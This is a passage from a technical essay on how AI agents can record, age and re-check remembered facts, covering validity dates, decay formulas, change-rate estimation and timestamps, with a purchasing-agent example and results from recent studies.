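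The end date depends on what people tell the system. Until Zep infers that a fact has ended, it shows the model a date range running to "present". In June, the agent could therefore read that supplier A's delivery time has been 12 days from February to the present, even if nobody had checked since February. Zep warns that the dates don't establish that a fact is true. None of the four timestamps records when a fact was last checked, so a developer who wants that has to add it. Zep may also miss implicit conflicts, and it is one of the systems Chao and colleagues tested on them.

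A deadline should be recorded separately from the end of an entry's valid period. Under Zep's July 2026 update, *More accurate fact validity dates*, plans and promises count as valid from the moment somebody states them, and a soft deadline no longer ends their validity. For the promise to the sales team, 15 April therefore belongs in the resolve-by field. If the agent entered it as the end of the valid period, the promise would drop out of the current entries just as it became overdue.

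### Strong evidence can be out of date

A single confidence figure can't show both how good the evidence was and whether it is still current. Suppose the agent is 60% confident in a delivery time. It might have found that time in an anonymous forum post this morning, or in a signed contract from two years ago. In the first case it should look for a better source, and in the second it should check whether the contract still applies.

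*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents that marks the evidence for each claim as unknown, partial or proven, and separately marks the claim as fresh or stale. When an agent verifies something about a program, the system stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact values or lines the agent relied on. If their hash later changes, the claim becomes stale, but its evidence mark stays the same. A conclusion drawn from several claims gets the weakest evidence mark among them. If any of the claims is stale, the system withholds the conclusion and lists what the agent has to re-check, even if the agent had proven them all.

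Sometimes the source has changed and the agent can't get the new version. In one example, a program uses a base rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and an update arrives with the base rate unchanged and the VIP rate missing. The claim about the base rate still holds, but the claim about the VIP rate becomes *unprovable*, so the agent should report the gap and not guess. The program keeps using 0.80, since losing the proof doesn't show that the value is wrong.

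Hsu and colleagues tested a reduced version on seven artificial programs with 96 behaviours each. After an update, an agent had to name the behaviours it could no longer vouch for, usually about 17. Some sessions had the hashed records, some had a notes file stating that an earlier session had checked each behaviour and where, and the rest had no records. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed behaviours and false alarms. The smaller of two models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a median score of 1.00 with the hashed records, 0.27 with the notes and 0.29 with no records.

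The notes therefore gave no detectable benefit, although they were complete and correct. They lacked the content the earlier session had checked against. A provenance link should include some of that content, such as the words "delivery in 12 days" or a hash of the page, because the address alone won't reveal a change. The level of detail also matters, since a system that tracked whole files would have flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours.

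Claude Sonnet 5, the larger model, had median scores between 0.97 and 1.00 in all three conditions. It could usually reconstruct the old values because the program it was maintaining still contained them. A purchasing agent has no such copy of what supplier A's website showed in March. An agent can also misuse accurate records. In the one Haiku session that scored badly with hashed records, the system returned the right list, but the agent convinced itself to reject most of it.

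The method only partly suits a purchasing agent. A hash only reveals changes to the source, so if supplier A slows down without editing its delivery page, the entry still counts as fresh. Withholding every stale entry would also be too strict for an agent that has to order something today. It may do better using an old delivery time with a larger safety margin.

The separation is still useful. In the four records above, the range and source show how strong the evidence was, while the last-checked time and change rate show how far to trust it now. The agent should leave the recorded range at 10–14 days and make any adjustment for the entry's age when reading it. If it widened the range instead, a later session couldn't tell whether deliveries were erratic or the entry was old.

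### Forgetting unused notes is a different thing

Many memory systems have a feature called decay, which usually measures how long a note has gone unused. An influential early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulates 25 characters living in a small village. Each memory has a description, a creation time and a last access time. The system chooses which memories to show the model by adding up scores for relevance, importance and recency. The recency score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the system last retrieved the memory.

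Zhong, Guo and colleagues, in *MemoryBank*, borrow a curve from the psychology of human forgetting. The share of a memory that remains is

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

where $t$ is the time since the last recall and $S$ is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to zero. Zhong and colleagues wanted a chatbot companion that forgets in a natural way, and for that purpose the formula makes sense.

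Both formulas give the wrong answer if an agent takes them as a measure of truth. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the delivery time every morning and hasn't opened the tariff forecast since 1 March. When the warehouse closes on 20 March, the agent has just read the delivery time, which resets its clock and gives it a recency score of 1 in the village system. The tariff forecast's score has fallen to about 0.10. Under MemoryBank's formula, with $t$ in days, the delivery time has a strength of 20 and will lose only 5% by the next morning, while almost nothing remains of the forecast. The agent is therefore most likely to see the delivery time, which has just become false. *Time and Space* (2026) notes the underlying problem with the village system, that a timestamp on a memory is not a period during which a fact holds.

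Measuring a note's age from when the agent wrote it would stop use from renewing the note, but a single decay rate for all notes would still be too crude. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), a search that favoured recent notes at a single rate did worse on one measure than a search with no model of time, because it penalised lasting facts along with short-lived ones. Setting the rate by type of memory worked better. Language models that saw the age of each session and reasoned about it while answering had higher overall accuracy than either approach, which is a good reason to show the agent the dates.

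### What current tools record by default

Popular tools leave most of these fields to the developer or the agent. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, stores notes as ordinary files. When Claude lists the files, it gets their names and sizes but no dates. Editing a note replaces the old text, so no history remains unless the application keeps one. But the developer controls what the tool returns and could add a date to each line of the listing.

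Claude Code also keeps its notes as plain text. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting rules, and offers a command that has Claude look for problems such as references to files that no longer exist. *memory aging*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code's source code, describes a warning on notes more than a day old. The warning gives the note's age in words, such as "47 days old", and instructs the model to verify the note against the current code. According to a comment in the source, models are poor at date arithmetic and don't react to a raw timestamp in the same way.

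This warning is useful and takes almost no effort, but it relies on the file's last-modified time. If the agent corrects one line, every other claim in the file looks new, and a claim that the agent checks but doesn't change still looks old.

### What to drop first

The full records above have up to twelve fields. With one field per line, fewer than twenty entries would fill 200 lines, the most that Anthropic recommends for an instruction file in Claude Code. Longer files take up more of the context window, and Claude follows them less reliably. The agent could instead keep the full records in a database and load only the claim, its age and a warning if a date has passed. Zep similarly gives the model each fact with only its date range.

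Software can also fill in some fields without the model. A database can set the time of writing, and Zep links each fact to its episode automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* shows that software can also close old versions without calling a language model. Its system, MemStrata, stores facts as subject, relation and object, and uses a fixed rule to retire the old value when a new one contradicts it. The rule would replace "supplier A, delivers in, 20 days" when a new delivery time is recorded, but it would not update the delivery time when the warehouse address changes.

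The fields that require judgement take the most work to fill in, and there is little evidence on how useful each one is. Hsu and colleagues compared whole records rather than individual fields, and they could not measure the cost because of a logging failure. The first field to drop is probably the change rate for each entry, because one rate for all delivery times and another for all prices would work nearly as well. For simple estimates, the agent can also leave out what would overturn them, since a result outside the estimated range already suggests a check. The date from which a fact was true matters mainly when somebody has to explain or correct past decisions.

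For plans, it is worth the effort to list what each entry depends on. Hsu and colleagues point out that if a claim's record omits something the claim depends on, the agent gets no signal when that thing changes, and the claim looks as sound as before. If an entry has to be shortened, the last details to remove should be the claim, its source and the time it was last checked, along with the person and due date for a promise. For facts the agent can look up in one step, such as the current stock level, it needs to record only where to look.

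## Lowering confidence while nothing is observed

Suppose the agent's reorder plan assumes that supplier A is the cheapest. The agent last checked this on 1 March, and by 31 March it has heard nothing to the contrary. In *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*, Dean and Kanazawa (1988) observed that a program that can't establish that a fact has ended may have to go on believing it indefinitely. They proposed using statistics on how long such facts usually last. How the agent should use these statistics depends on the kind of entry, and for some entries its confidence shouldn't fall at all.

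### Facts that can change and change back

Suppose five similar suppliers compete on price. While supplier A is the cheapest, it loses that position at a rate of $\lambda = 0.02$ a day. While it isn't, it regains the position at a rate of $\mu = 0.005$ a day. Let $q$ be the probability that the entry no longer holds. Each day $q$ grows by 2% of the probability that A is still the cheapest and shrinks by 0.5% of the probability that it isn't:

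$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \lambda(1-q) - \mu q = \lambda - \kappa q, \qquad \kappa = \lambda + \mu$$

The two flows balance at $q_\infty = \lambda/\kappa$, here 0.8. From any other starting point, the gap to $q_\infty$ closes at the rate $\kappa$, so

$$q(t) = q_\infty + \big(q(0) - q_\infty\big)e^{-\kappa t}$$

Wu and colleagues use this formula in ERRAND. If the agent was certain on 1 March, $q(0)$ is 0 and its doubt grows as follows. The last column shows what happens if the agent wrongly assumes that A can never regain its position.

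| Days since the check | Doubt, if A can return | Doubt, if A can't return |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13% | 13% |
| 30 | 42% | 45% |
| 90 | 72% | 83% |
| 365 | 80% | 99.9% |

The agent's doubt that its recorded supplier is the cheapest passes 50% near day 39. From then on it should assume that some other supplier is cheaper, even though it has seen no other price. After a year, doubt has settled at 80%, because there are five similar suppliers and each is the cheapest about a fifth of the time. By then the entry is useless, and the agent should be no more confident in that supplier than in one it had never looked at.

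Simple half-life rules have no such floor. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, halves the confidence in a fact every 30 days by default. Confidence that supplier A is the cheapest therefore falls towards zero, but a probability of zero would mean that A is certainly not the cheapest. A 30-day half-life also implies that every kind of fact changes at a rate of 2.3% a day. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) varies the rate by category, yet even facts about a user's identity have a half-life of 19 days and keep only 0.2% of their weight after six months. A system might use such a weight to rank notes, but the weight can't be the probability that a fact is still true.

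When Wu and colleagues set $\mu$ to zero in their agent's beliefs, so that it ignored the possibility of return, its success rate fell from 71.3% to 66.3% with about the same checking effort. Facts in that simulated world returned to their old values at least as fast as they left them, so the drop would be smaller for facts that seldom return. Robots that map buildings face a similar problem. Many use a *persistence filter*, which estimates whether an object is still where the robot last saw it. *Perpetua* (2025) lists as one of the filter's limitations that it treats a vanished object as gone for good.

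The filter does handle one thing that agents' notes usually omit. As *PreSIST* (2026) explains, it allows for a detector that sometimes misses an object and sometimes reports one that isn't there. An agent's checks are fallible too. Suppose that on 31 March it consults a price comparison site that is wrong one time in ten, and the site still lists A as the cheapest. By Bayes' theorem, doubt falls from 42% to about 7.5%:

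$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.1}{0.42 \times 0.1 + 0.58 \times 0.9} \approx 0.075$$

The clock then restarts with $q(0)$ at 0.075. When Wu and colleagues changed their agent to adjust its doubt in the same way whether a check confirmed or refuted a fact, its success rate fell to 58.3%, the largest drop from any single change they tried.

### Forecasts with a deadline

The tariff forecast gives 40% for the 100 days from 1 March to 9 June. Assume a constant *hazard*, which means that the chance of the tariff taking effect tomorrow, if it hasn't yet, is the same every day. Now picture 1,000 situations like this one. The tariff takes effect by 9 June in 400 of them, and in 264 of those it has already done so by 30 April, after 60 days. An agent that knows on 30 April that there is no tariff must be in one of the other 736. In 136 of these the tariff arrives during the last 40 days, so the forecast should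 be 136/736, or about 18%. For a forecast $p_0$ over $D$ days, the general formula is

$$p(t) = 1 - (1 - p_0)^{(D-t)/D}$$

If the agent leaves the forecast at 40%, its expected Brier score on 30 April is about 0.197, compared with about 0.151 for the revised forecast.

The calculation relies on the agent having observed that the tariff isn't in force. An agent that has read no news since 1 March doesn't know this. It should still put 40% on the tariff taking effect by 9 June, but 26 of those 40 percentage points are now the probability that it is already in force, so it would be a mistake to place an order as though there were certainly no tariff. An agent that follows the news loosely, and had a 50% chance of hearing about a tariff that had taken effect, should be at about 31% if it has heard of none.

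The formula also assumes that nothing else the agent has read makes the event more or less likely. This is often wrong, because big events tend to be preceded by visible signs. Suppose the government has to publish a draft order 30 days before any tariff takes effect, and hadn't published one by 1 March. The whole 40% chance then falls in the last 70 days. If there is still no draft on 30 April, the tariff can't take effect before 30 May, and the forecast should be about 7%, far below the formula's 18%. If a draft has appeared, the agent needs a new forecast, which the formula can't provide.

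An agent can also become more confident when nothing happens. If an entry lists a 60% chance that supplier A will keep its price unchanged until 9 June, and the price hasn't changed by 30 April, the same arithmetic raises the 60% to about 82%. A rule that lowers every probability with age would wrongly lower this one.

### Quantities that drift

The reorder plan assumes sales of 40 units a day. Suppose this estimate has a standard deviation of 5, and that the true rate of sales moves up or down every day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

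$$\sigma^2(t) = \sigma_0^2 + s^2 t$$

After 25 days the variance is $25 + 4 \times 25 = 125$, so the standard deviation is about 11. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 55, which is far too high because many of the daily movements cancel out.

The best estimate is still 40 units a day, but the 95% range has widened from roughly 30–50 to 18–62, so the agent needs to reorder earlier. To be 90% sure that the stock will outlast a 12-day delivery, it would have to reorder at about 557 units with a fresh sales figure and at about 652 with one that is 25 days old, even ignoring any drift during the delivery. Working from the old figure therefore means holding about 95 more units of stock, which the agent can weigh against the effort of asking for a new sales report.

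Sales may instead tend to return to a long-run average. If a twentieth of the gap between current sales and that average closes each day, the standard deviation levels off at about 6.4, and the best estimate should move back towards the average. If sales are seasonal, the estimate should follow the seasonal pattern.

Drift is also the wrong model for a value that jumps, as supplier A's delivery time did when the warehouse closed. The agent should instead keep the old range and attach a growing probability that it no longer applies. At the recorded change rate of 1% a day, counting from the evidence of 26 February, that probability was about 20% on the day of the closure.

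### Estimating change rates from a few checks

Dividing the number of changes found by the number of days covered gives too low an estimate of the change rate. Cho (2001) explains why in *Crawling the Web*, a study of crawlers, the programs search engines use to revisit web pages and refresh their stored copies. When a crawler finds a page altered, the page may have changed several times since the last visit, but the estimate counts only one change. If changes arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ and visits are $I$ days apart, the chance of finding a change on a visit is $1 - e^{-\lambda I}$, so the estimate averages $(1 - e^{-\lambda I})/I$ instead of $\lambda$. For a page that changes once a week on average and is visited every two weeks, this is only 43% of the true rate. More visits at the same spacing don't correct the error, because they miss the same share of changes.

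Cho's correction works from the visits that found nothing new. If $\bar{X}$ of $n$ visits found the page unchanged, then $\bar{X}/n$ estimates $e^{-\lambda I}$, which leads to

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{1}{I}\ln\frac{\bar{X} + 0.5}{n + 0.5}$$

The added halves keep the result finite when every visit finds a change. With 100 daily visits, 70 of which find nothing, the simple estimate is 0.30 changes a day and the corrected one is about 0.35. Cho tried both on several months of real web histories, keeping only one visit a week. The corrected estimate was closer to the rate in the full record for 83% of the pages, and its average bias was about 15%, compared with more than 35% for the simple estimate. The test covered only pages with a moderate rate of change, because Cho had excluded any that changed too often or too rarely for a reliable comparison.

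An agent rarely checks at even intervals, and a change found after one hour is more informative about the rate than a change found after ten. For uneven gaps, Cho picks the rate that makes the observed pattern most probable. In one example, four checks come after gaps of 6, 4, 3 and 7 hours, and the first and third find a change. The estimate is 2.67 changes in 20 hours, although only two checks found a change.

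Knowing when the last change happened helps even more. If a crawler visits a weekly-changing page once a month for five months and sees only whether it has changed, its estimate of the rate of change is 43% too low on average. If the page also shows when it last changed, the bias almost disappears. So when supplier A announces a new delivery time, it's worth asking when it took effect.

A fact that has changed and then changed back looks as though it never changed. If the agent compares prices 30 days after each time it found A to be the cheapest, it will find another supplier ahead in 42% of cases. The simple estimate of the rate at which A loses the lead is then 1.4% a day and Cho's is about 1.8%, while the true rate is 2%. To estimate the rates of both losing and regaining the lead correctly, the agent also has to record how often A regains it.

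Most entries have too short a history for any of this. Suppose the agent has followed supplier A's delivery time for 60 days without seeing a change. Its own record suggests a rate of zero, and an agent that believed this would never check again. In fact 60 quiet days only rule out rates above about 5% a day with 95% confidence. The remedy is to borrow from similar entries. If ten comparable suppliers changed their delivery times six times in a combined 600 days, the typical rate is 1% a day. The agent can treat this as though it had watched supplier A for another 200 days and seen two changes:

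$$\hat\lambda = \frac{2 + 0}{200 + 60} \approx 0.8\% \text{ a day}$$

If A had changed three times in those 60 days, its own record would give 5% a day and the combined estimate would be 1.9% a day. The 200 days are a judgement about how similar the suppliers are, and A's own history counts for more once it is longer than that. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot's map, where each object has its own survival rate but starts from a prior based on similar-looking objects. *PreSIST* gets its starting values from a model that interprets images and text. A purchasing agent could ask a language model how long delivery terms usually last, as long as it replaces the guess with real observations.

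Sometimes an agent only needs to know whether an entry changes quickly or slowly. Cho starts with equal odds that a page changes weekly or monthly. If a check after five days finds a change, the probability of "weekly" rises to 77%, and a second change five days later raises it to 92%. Two checks are enough to choose between the two rates fairly confidently, but far too few to estimate a rate from scratch.

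The source's wording is evidence too, and memory systems tend to discard it. "We are delivering in 12 days" suggests a temporary state more than "we deliver in 12 days" does. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of statements that differed only in this way and had them write notes. In 210 of 381 pairs the model changed "is working" to "works", and it never made the opposite change. This can affect later decisions. One model, GLM-5.2, acted without asking the user on 64% of the notes with "works" and 40% of those with "is working". Other models showed a smaller difference, none, or in one case the reverse. The wording is therefore a weak signal, but its loss is another reason to keep some of the source's words in the provenance link.

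### When a steady rate misleads

All of these formulas can be badly wrong if changes are concentrated in a few entries or on a few dates. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official directory for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, for 89 days. On a typical day, about 1.5% of the entries changed. If every entry had the same chance of changing each day, 36% would change at least once in 30 days, but only 11.9% did. Three quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. An agent that applied the average rate to every entry would have overestimated the share that changed within 30 days by a factor of about three.

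The agent should allow for entries that change at different rates. Suppose half of all suppliers never alter their delivery times and the other half do so at a rate of 4% a day. Applying the average rate of 2% to every supplier would give an unchecked entry an 83% chance of being out of date after 90 days. The correct figure is 49%, because only half of the suppliers ever change. A check that finds no change should therefore reset the doubt about the entry and raise the estimated probability that the supplier is a stable one. After one such check at 30 days, that probability rises from 50% to 77%, and the expected rate of change falls from 2% to 0.9% a day. The agent can then wait longer before it checks again.

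The age of the fact itself also matters. Among directory entries that Bharti could follow from their first appearance, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 entry-days in the first week to about 7 in the tenth. Delivery terms that supplier A introduced last week may likewise deserve more doubt than terms it has kept for years, even if the agent checked both this morning. A Weibull curve can represent this early instability. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one for agent memory, but the curve measures time since the last retrieval, as MemoryBank's does.

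Some bursts of change follow a schedule. Suppose supplier A revises its terms only on the first day of each quarter, with a 30% chance of a change each time. An entry that was correct on 1 March will still be correct on 31 March, but has a 30% chance of being out of date on 1 April. A constant rate with the same quarterly total would put that chance at 11% on 31 March, which is too high, and 12% on 2 April, which is much too low. The agent should combine the chances of change on the dates when change is possible, instead of counting days.

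Facts also change together. The reorder plan depends on the delivery time, the rate of sales and A's price advantage. If each carries 20% doubt and they change independently, the chance that at least one has changed is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Wu and colleagues combine facts in this way. But a new tariff could change all three at once. If they always changed together, the chance that at least one had changed would be only 20%, but the chance that all three had changed would rise from 0.8% to 20%. Wu and colleagues tested their assumption by making related facts change together. Re-checking raised performance by 6.8 percentage points, compared with the 4.9 their formulas had predicted, partly because neighbouring facts took little effort to check together. Assuming independence was therefore cautious for choosing checks in that test, but it is dangerous for estimating the worst case. An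 agent that finds one of the three facts changed should immediately raise its doubt about the other two.

The most basic objection is that elapsed time is a poor guide to which entries are wrong. Bharti examined a scanner that stored 18,543 verdicts on directory descriptions, each verdict with an expiry date. In 747 cases the description had changed from the version the scanner read, but only 13 of those verdicts had expired. About half of the 747 were already out of date when the scanner wrote them, because it had read an old copy of the directory. An expiry date counted from the time of writing cannot catch that error. Lowering confidence at a different rate for each type of entry does not always help either. In *Caching for the Future*, the gains from doing so shrank with stronger language models and became losses on tasks about consolidating facts. In ERRAND, checks scheduled by half-life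 also did badly once the world stopped changing at the assumed pace.

These results are evidence against judging an entry by its age alone. A doubt of 4% means that about four entries in a hundred are wrong, but the agent can't tell which four from their age. Where the agent can watch the source, it should compare a hash of the text to find them before it relies on any estimate of decay. No hash can track supplier A's actual delivery speed, so until the next order arrives, the agent has only the elapsed time and a rough idea of how often suppliers change.

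## Noticing that time has passed

Every formula for lowering confidence needs the number of days since the last check, which an agent cannot sense. A language model computes only while reading or writing text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai et al., 2025) calls the rest of the time a standby state, in which nothing runs. If the head of sales writes to the purchasing agent on 1 March and again on 20 April, the second message follows the first in the context window just as it would if they were sent a minute apart.

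### What a model can infer without a clock

A model with no date in its context relies on its training data to judge what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as the present by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2019 there", where "was" places 2019 in the past and "will" places it in the future. In models trained to follow instructions, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. An agent still running on such a model two years after that data ends will tend to place the present too early.

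Wang and colleagues point out that a model produces output at a fairly steady speed, so it could in principle use the length of its output to estimate how long it has been writing. Length is a poor guide to the time between messages, because a person may spend an hour on two lines or paste in a long document within seconds. Some models rely on length even when they have timestamps. Wang and colleagues showed models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. When timestamps showed that the shorter response had taken longer, a small Qwen model chose correctly in 27% of cases, while QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in 99%.

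Newer agents can estimate how much time has passed, but they mostly do so by reading their own records. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they had spent on a task they had just finished. With the session intact, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the error for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached a factor of about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. On the remaining tasks, all three agents were off by a factor of 2 or less.

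### Timestamps, clocks and computed differences

A *timestamp* is a date and time that the system writes into the context, for example at the start of each message. The agent can use timestamps to work out how much time has passed, but it still has to pick the two relevant dates and subtract one from the other.

A *clock tool* returns the current time when the agent calls it. The agent has to think to call it, and a single reading doesn't show how long anything has taken. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, Fable 5.1 was told to work on a question for 75 seconds. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes.

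A *computed difference* is the result of a subtraction that software has already done, such as "last checked 53 days ago" or "deadline passed 5 days ago". The agent doesn't have to remember to work it out.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Agents running on GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 32% when they were also told the seconds left at every turn. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate under a limit.

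The countdown still left much of the problem unsolved. Repeatedly telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency worked better, even though the messages gave no times, so part of the difficulty must be turning "137 seconds left" into a decision to settle. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves raised the share of deals from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, more than the countdown did in the same batch. But for GPT-5-mini the share fell slightly, from 16% to 14%, so developers can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

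### Deciding whether old information will do

An agent that knows how much time has passed must also judge whether the gap matters. An airport code looked up three months ago is still good, but a price from a live auction may be out of date within three minutes. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025, revised for publication in 2026), Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues test this judgement with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. The information changes slowly in 29 of the scenarios, at a moderate pace in 25 and quickly in 22. In each conversation, the agent has already called a tool, and the user then asks something that the agent could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again.

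Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the gap before the last question. The gaps are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours in a fast-changing scenario, and around three minutes, three days and three months in a slow one. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again. Cheng and colleagues dropped the versions on which the judges were unsure, leaving 3,016 of 5,592. The judges wanted a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904.

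An agent can make two opposite errors here. It can rely on a result that is probably out of date, or it can repeat a call for something that has almost certainly not changed, which wastes time and money. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that never called a tool again would agree with people 63% of the time. Cheng and colleagues use a *normalized alignment rate* instead:

$$\text{NAR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)$$

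Here $a$ is the share of cases where people wanted a new tool call and the model made one, and $b$ is the share of cases where people wanted a direct answer and the model didn't call the tool. A model that never calls the tool scores 0 on $a$ and 1 on $b$, which gives 50%. A model that always calls it, or decides by tossing a coin, also scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, both when people wanted them to and when they didn't. Suppose a model calls the tool in 40% of the cases where people want it to and in 20% of the cases where they don't, for a score of 60%. If timestamps raise those figures to 60% and 40%, the score is still 60%, because the model has become more cautious without getting better at telling old information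 from fresh.

The models also called tools more often in conversations with many turns, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. The researchers suggest that models use the number of turns to estimate how much time has passed. This would mislead a purchasing agent, which would check its notes after a busy morning but not after a month without messages. The timestamps had little influence on the models' visible reasoning, and fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from six Qwen3 models contained one.

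Cheng and colleagues then tried to improve the scores. A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. A longer prompt gave worked examples, such as a soil-moisture reading that is still good after five minutes but not after four days. It helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably and most other models very little. Further training worked best. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters to favour the responses that people preferred, and all five improved greatly on 26 scenarios left out of the training.

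These results are a limited guide to what agents should do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The models were also judged by what people preferred, which may differ from whether the information had actually changed. If an agent has its own record of how often delivery times change, that record is a better standard than anyone's intuition.

### Knowing the date and acting on it

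Agents can give advice that gets the order of dates wrong, even though seeing that 6 May comes before 5 June requires no such judgement. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations that a user resumes after a long gap. In one, the user talks to the agent on 1 March about a health check on 6 May. The agent's notes hold the appointment, advice on preparing for it, an unrelated invitation, and the user's plan to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening.

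Su and colleagues kept the notes and the question fixed and changed only the date. They covered up to 19 kinds of appointment, including visa interviews and thesis defences, and collected 940 responses from five models through a commercial service. On the day before the appointment, the agents correctly treated it as upcoming. When the appointment was 30 or 120 days in the past, agents that had read the clock still treated it as upcoming in 42 of 92 responses, and agents that hadn't read it did so in 31 of 32.

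Four of the models showed their reasoning, and in 342 of 346 responses it correctly included the fact that the date had passed. In 116 of the 346, the answer still advised the user to prepare. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote on 5 June that 6 May was a month ago, then advised the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

Su and colleagues also varied how the agent learned the date. The table compares the same models and appointments with and without each kind of help.

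| Help given | Past event treated as ahead, clock tool only | Past event treated as ahead, with help |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Result of a clock call already in the context | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Note with both dates and whether the event's date has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The note in the last row eliminated the error for every model. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents' main difficulty was deducing that the date had passed. Their other results don't fit that explanation well, since the agents had already deduced this in nearly all of their reasoning. In another condition, the user asked for advice as of a named date, and nothing stated whether the appointment was over. None of the 69 responses for dates after the appointment treated it as upcoming in that condition either. The note probably worked because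 it put the conclusion where the agent couldn't easily leave it out of the answer.

The wording of the old notes may have contributed to the error. "Rest tonight and carry on tomorrow" made sense in March, but it would make just as much sense on any other evening. Su and colleagues suggest that agents interpret such words relative to the day they read them. This may be why a longer gap didn't reduce errors. With a clock result already in the context, 18 of 93 responses were wrong after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. An agent that wrote calendar dates in its notes would avoid at least this source of confusion.

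Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split within models. Naming the current year in the system prompt changed the year one small model stated in 94.6% of cases, but corrected the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, at 100% and 53%. Whether the two findings share a cause is unknown, but both are reasons not to assume that an agent is using the date just because it states it correctly.

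The failure is much more common in some models than in others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B produced 111 of the 116 contradictory responses, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. The conversations were artificial, in Chinese, and built around a single question about the evening. Automated judges scored the answers, though two of them agreed in 366 of 379 cases on whether an answer treated the event as still to come.

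### When nobody recorded the outcome

An agent that notices the date has passed can make the opposite mistake of assuming the event took place. The user may have missed the health check or moved it to July. Su and colleagues therefore define the correct state after 6 May as *passed but unresolved*, meaning that the old preparations no longer apply and the agent doesn't know what happened.

When the note stated that the date had passed, 102 of 189 answers used words associated with completing the event. This overestimates the error, because the word search also picked up careful phrases such as "if you have finished". Even so, it suggests that "the date has passed" can easily be mistaken for "the event has been completed". Backlund and Petersson's vending agents made this mistake when they tried to stock goods on the morning of the expected delivery.

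The remedy is to note next to the date that no outcome has been recorded. On 20 April, the entry about the sales team should include the line "deadline passed 5 days ago; no answer recorded". The second half is a reminder to check the agent's sent messages before it apologises for a delay or assumes that it kept the promise. Su and colleagues' note contained only the two dates and whether the event's date had passed, so they didn't test whether adding this would help.

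An agent can also ask which event the user meant, but it should offer something useful at the same time. In 47 answers, the agent had checked the clock and no longer treated the event as upcoming. The judge accepted 41 of them. The other six only asked that question and gave no help with the evening.

### Supplying time outside the text

All these methods put the time into the text that the model reads. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds it directly into the model's internal calculations. The system converts the number of seconds since some event into 31 numerical features, which adjust the signals passing between the model's layers. Training changed only a small set of added weights and left the original weights of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged. The model then had to choose actions such as reusing a stored result, refreshing it or waiting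 for a job to finish.

The hidden-time model chose correctly in 93% of cases with the hidden time and 55% without it. A version trained on ordinary written timestamps reached 98.9%. The hidden-time model was correct in just 51% of cases on a rule about usage quotas that had appeared in its training only in combination with other rules.

The main advantage of a hidden channel is that nobody can alter it by writing into the prompt. When the text contained a false time, the model followed the hidden one in 91% of cases. That might protect an agent that reads emails from outsiders. The drawback is that the model also tends to follow a hidden time that is wrong. When Siavoshian and colleagues swapped in the time from another example, the model usually chose the action which that time implied. They recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, which would include checking a purchasing agent's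 deadlines and review dates.

### Putting the date relation beside each entry

The practical rule is that software should compare every recorded date with today's date and show the result beside the entry whenever the agent reads it. On 20 April, the four entries from 1 March would appear with these lines, assuming that the agent hasn't touched them since:

| Entry | Line added on 20 April |
|---|---|
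| Supplier A delivers within 12 days | Last checked 53 days ago; review 19 days overdue |
| 40% chance that the tariff takes effect by 9 June | 50 of 100 days left; not revised for 50 days |
| Tell the sales team by 15 April whether we will reorder | Deadline passed 5 days ago; no answer recorded |
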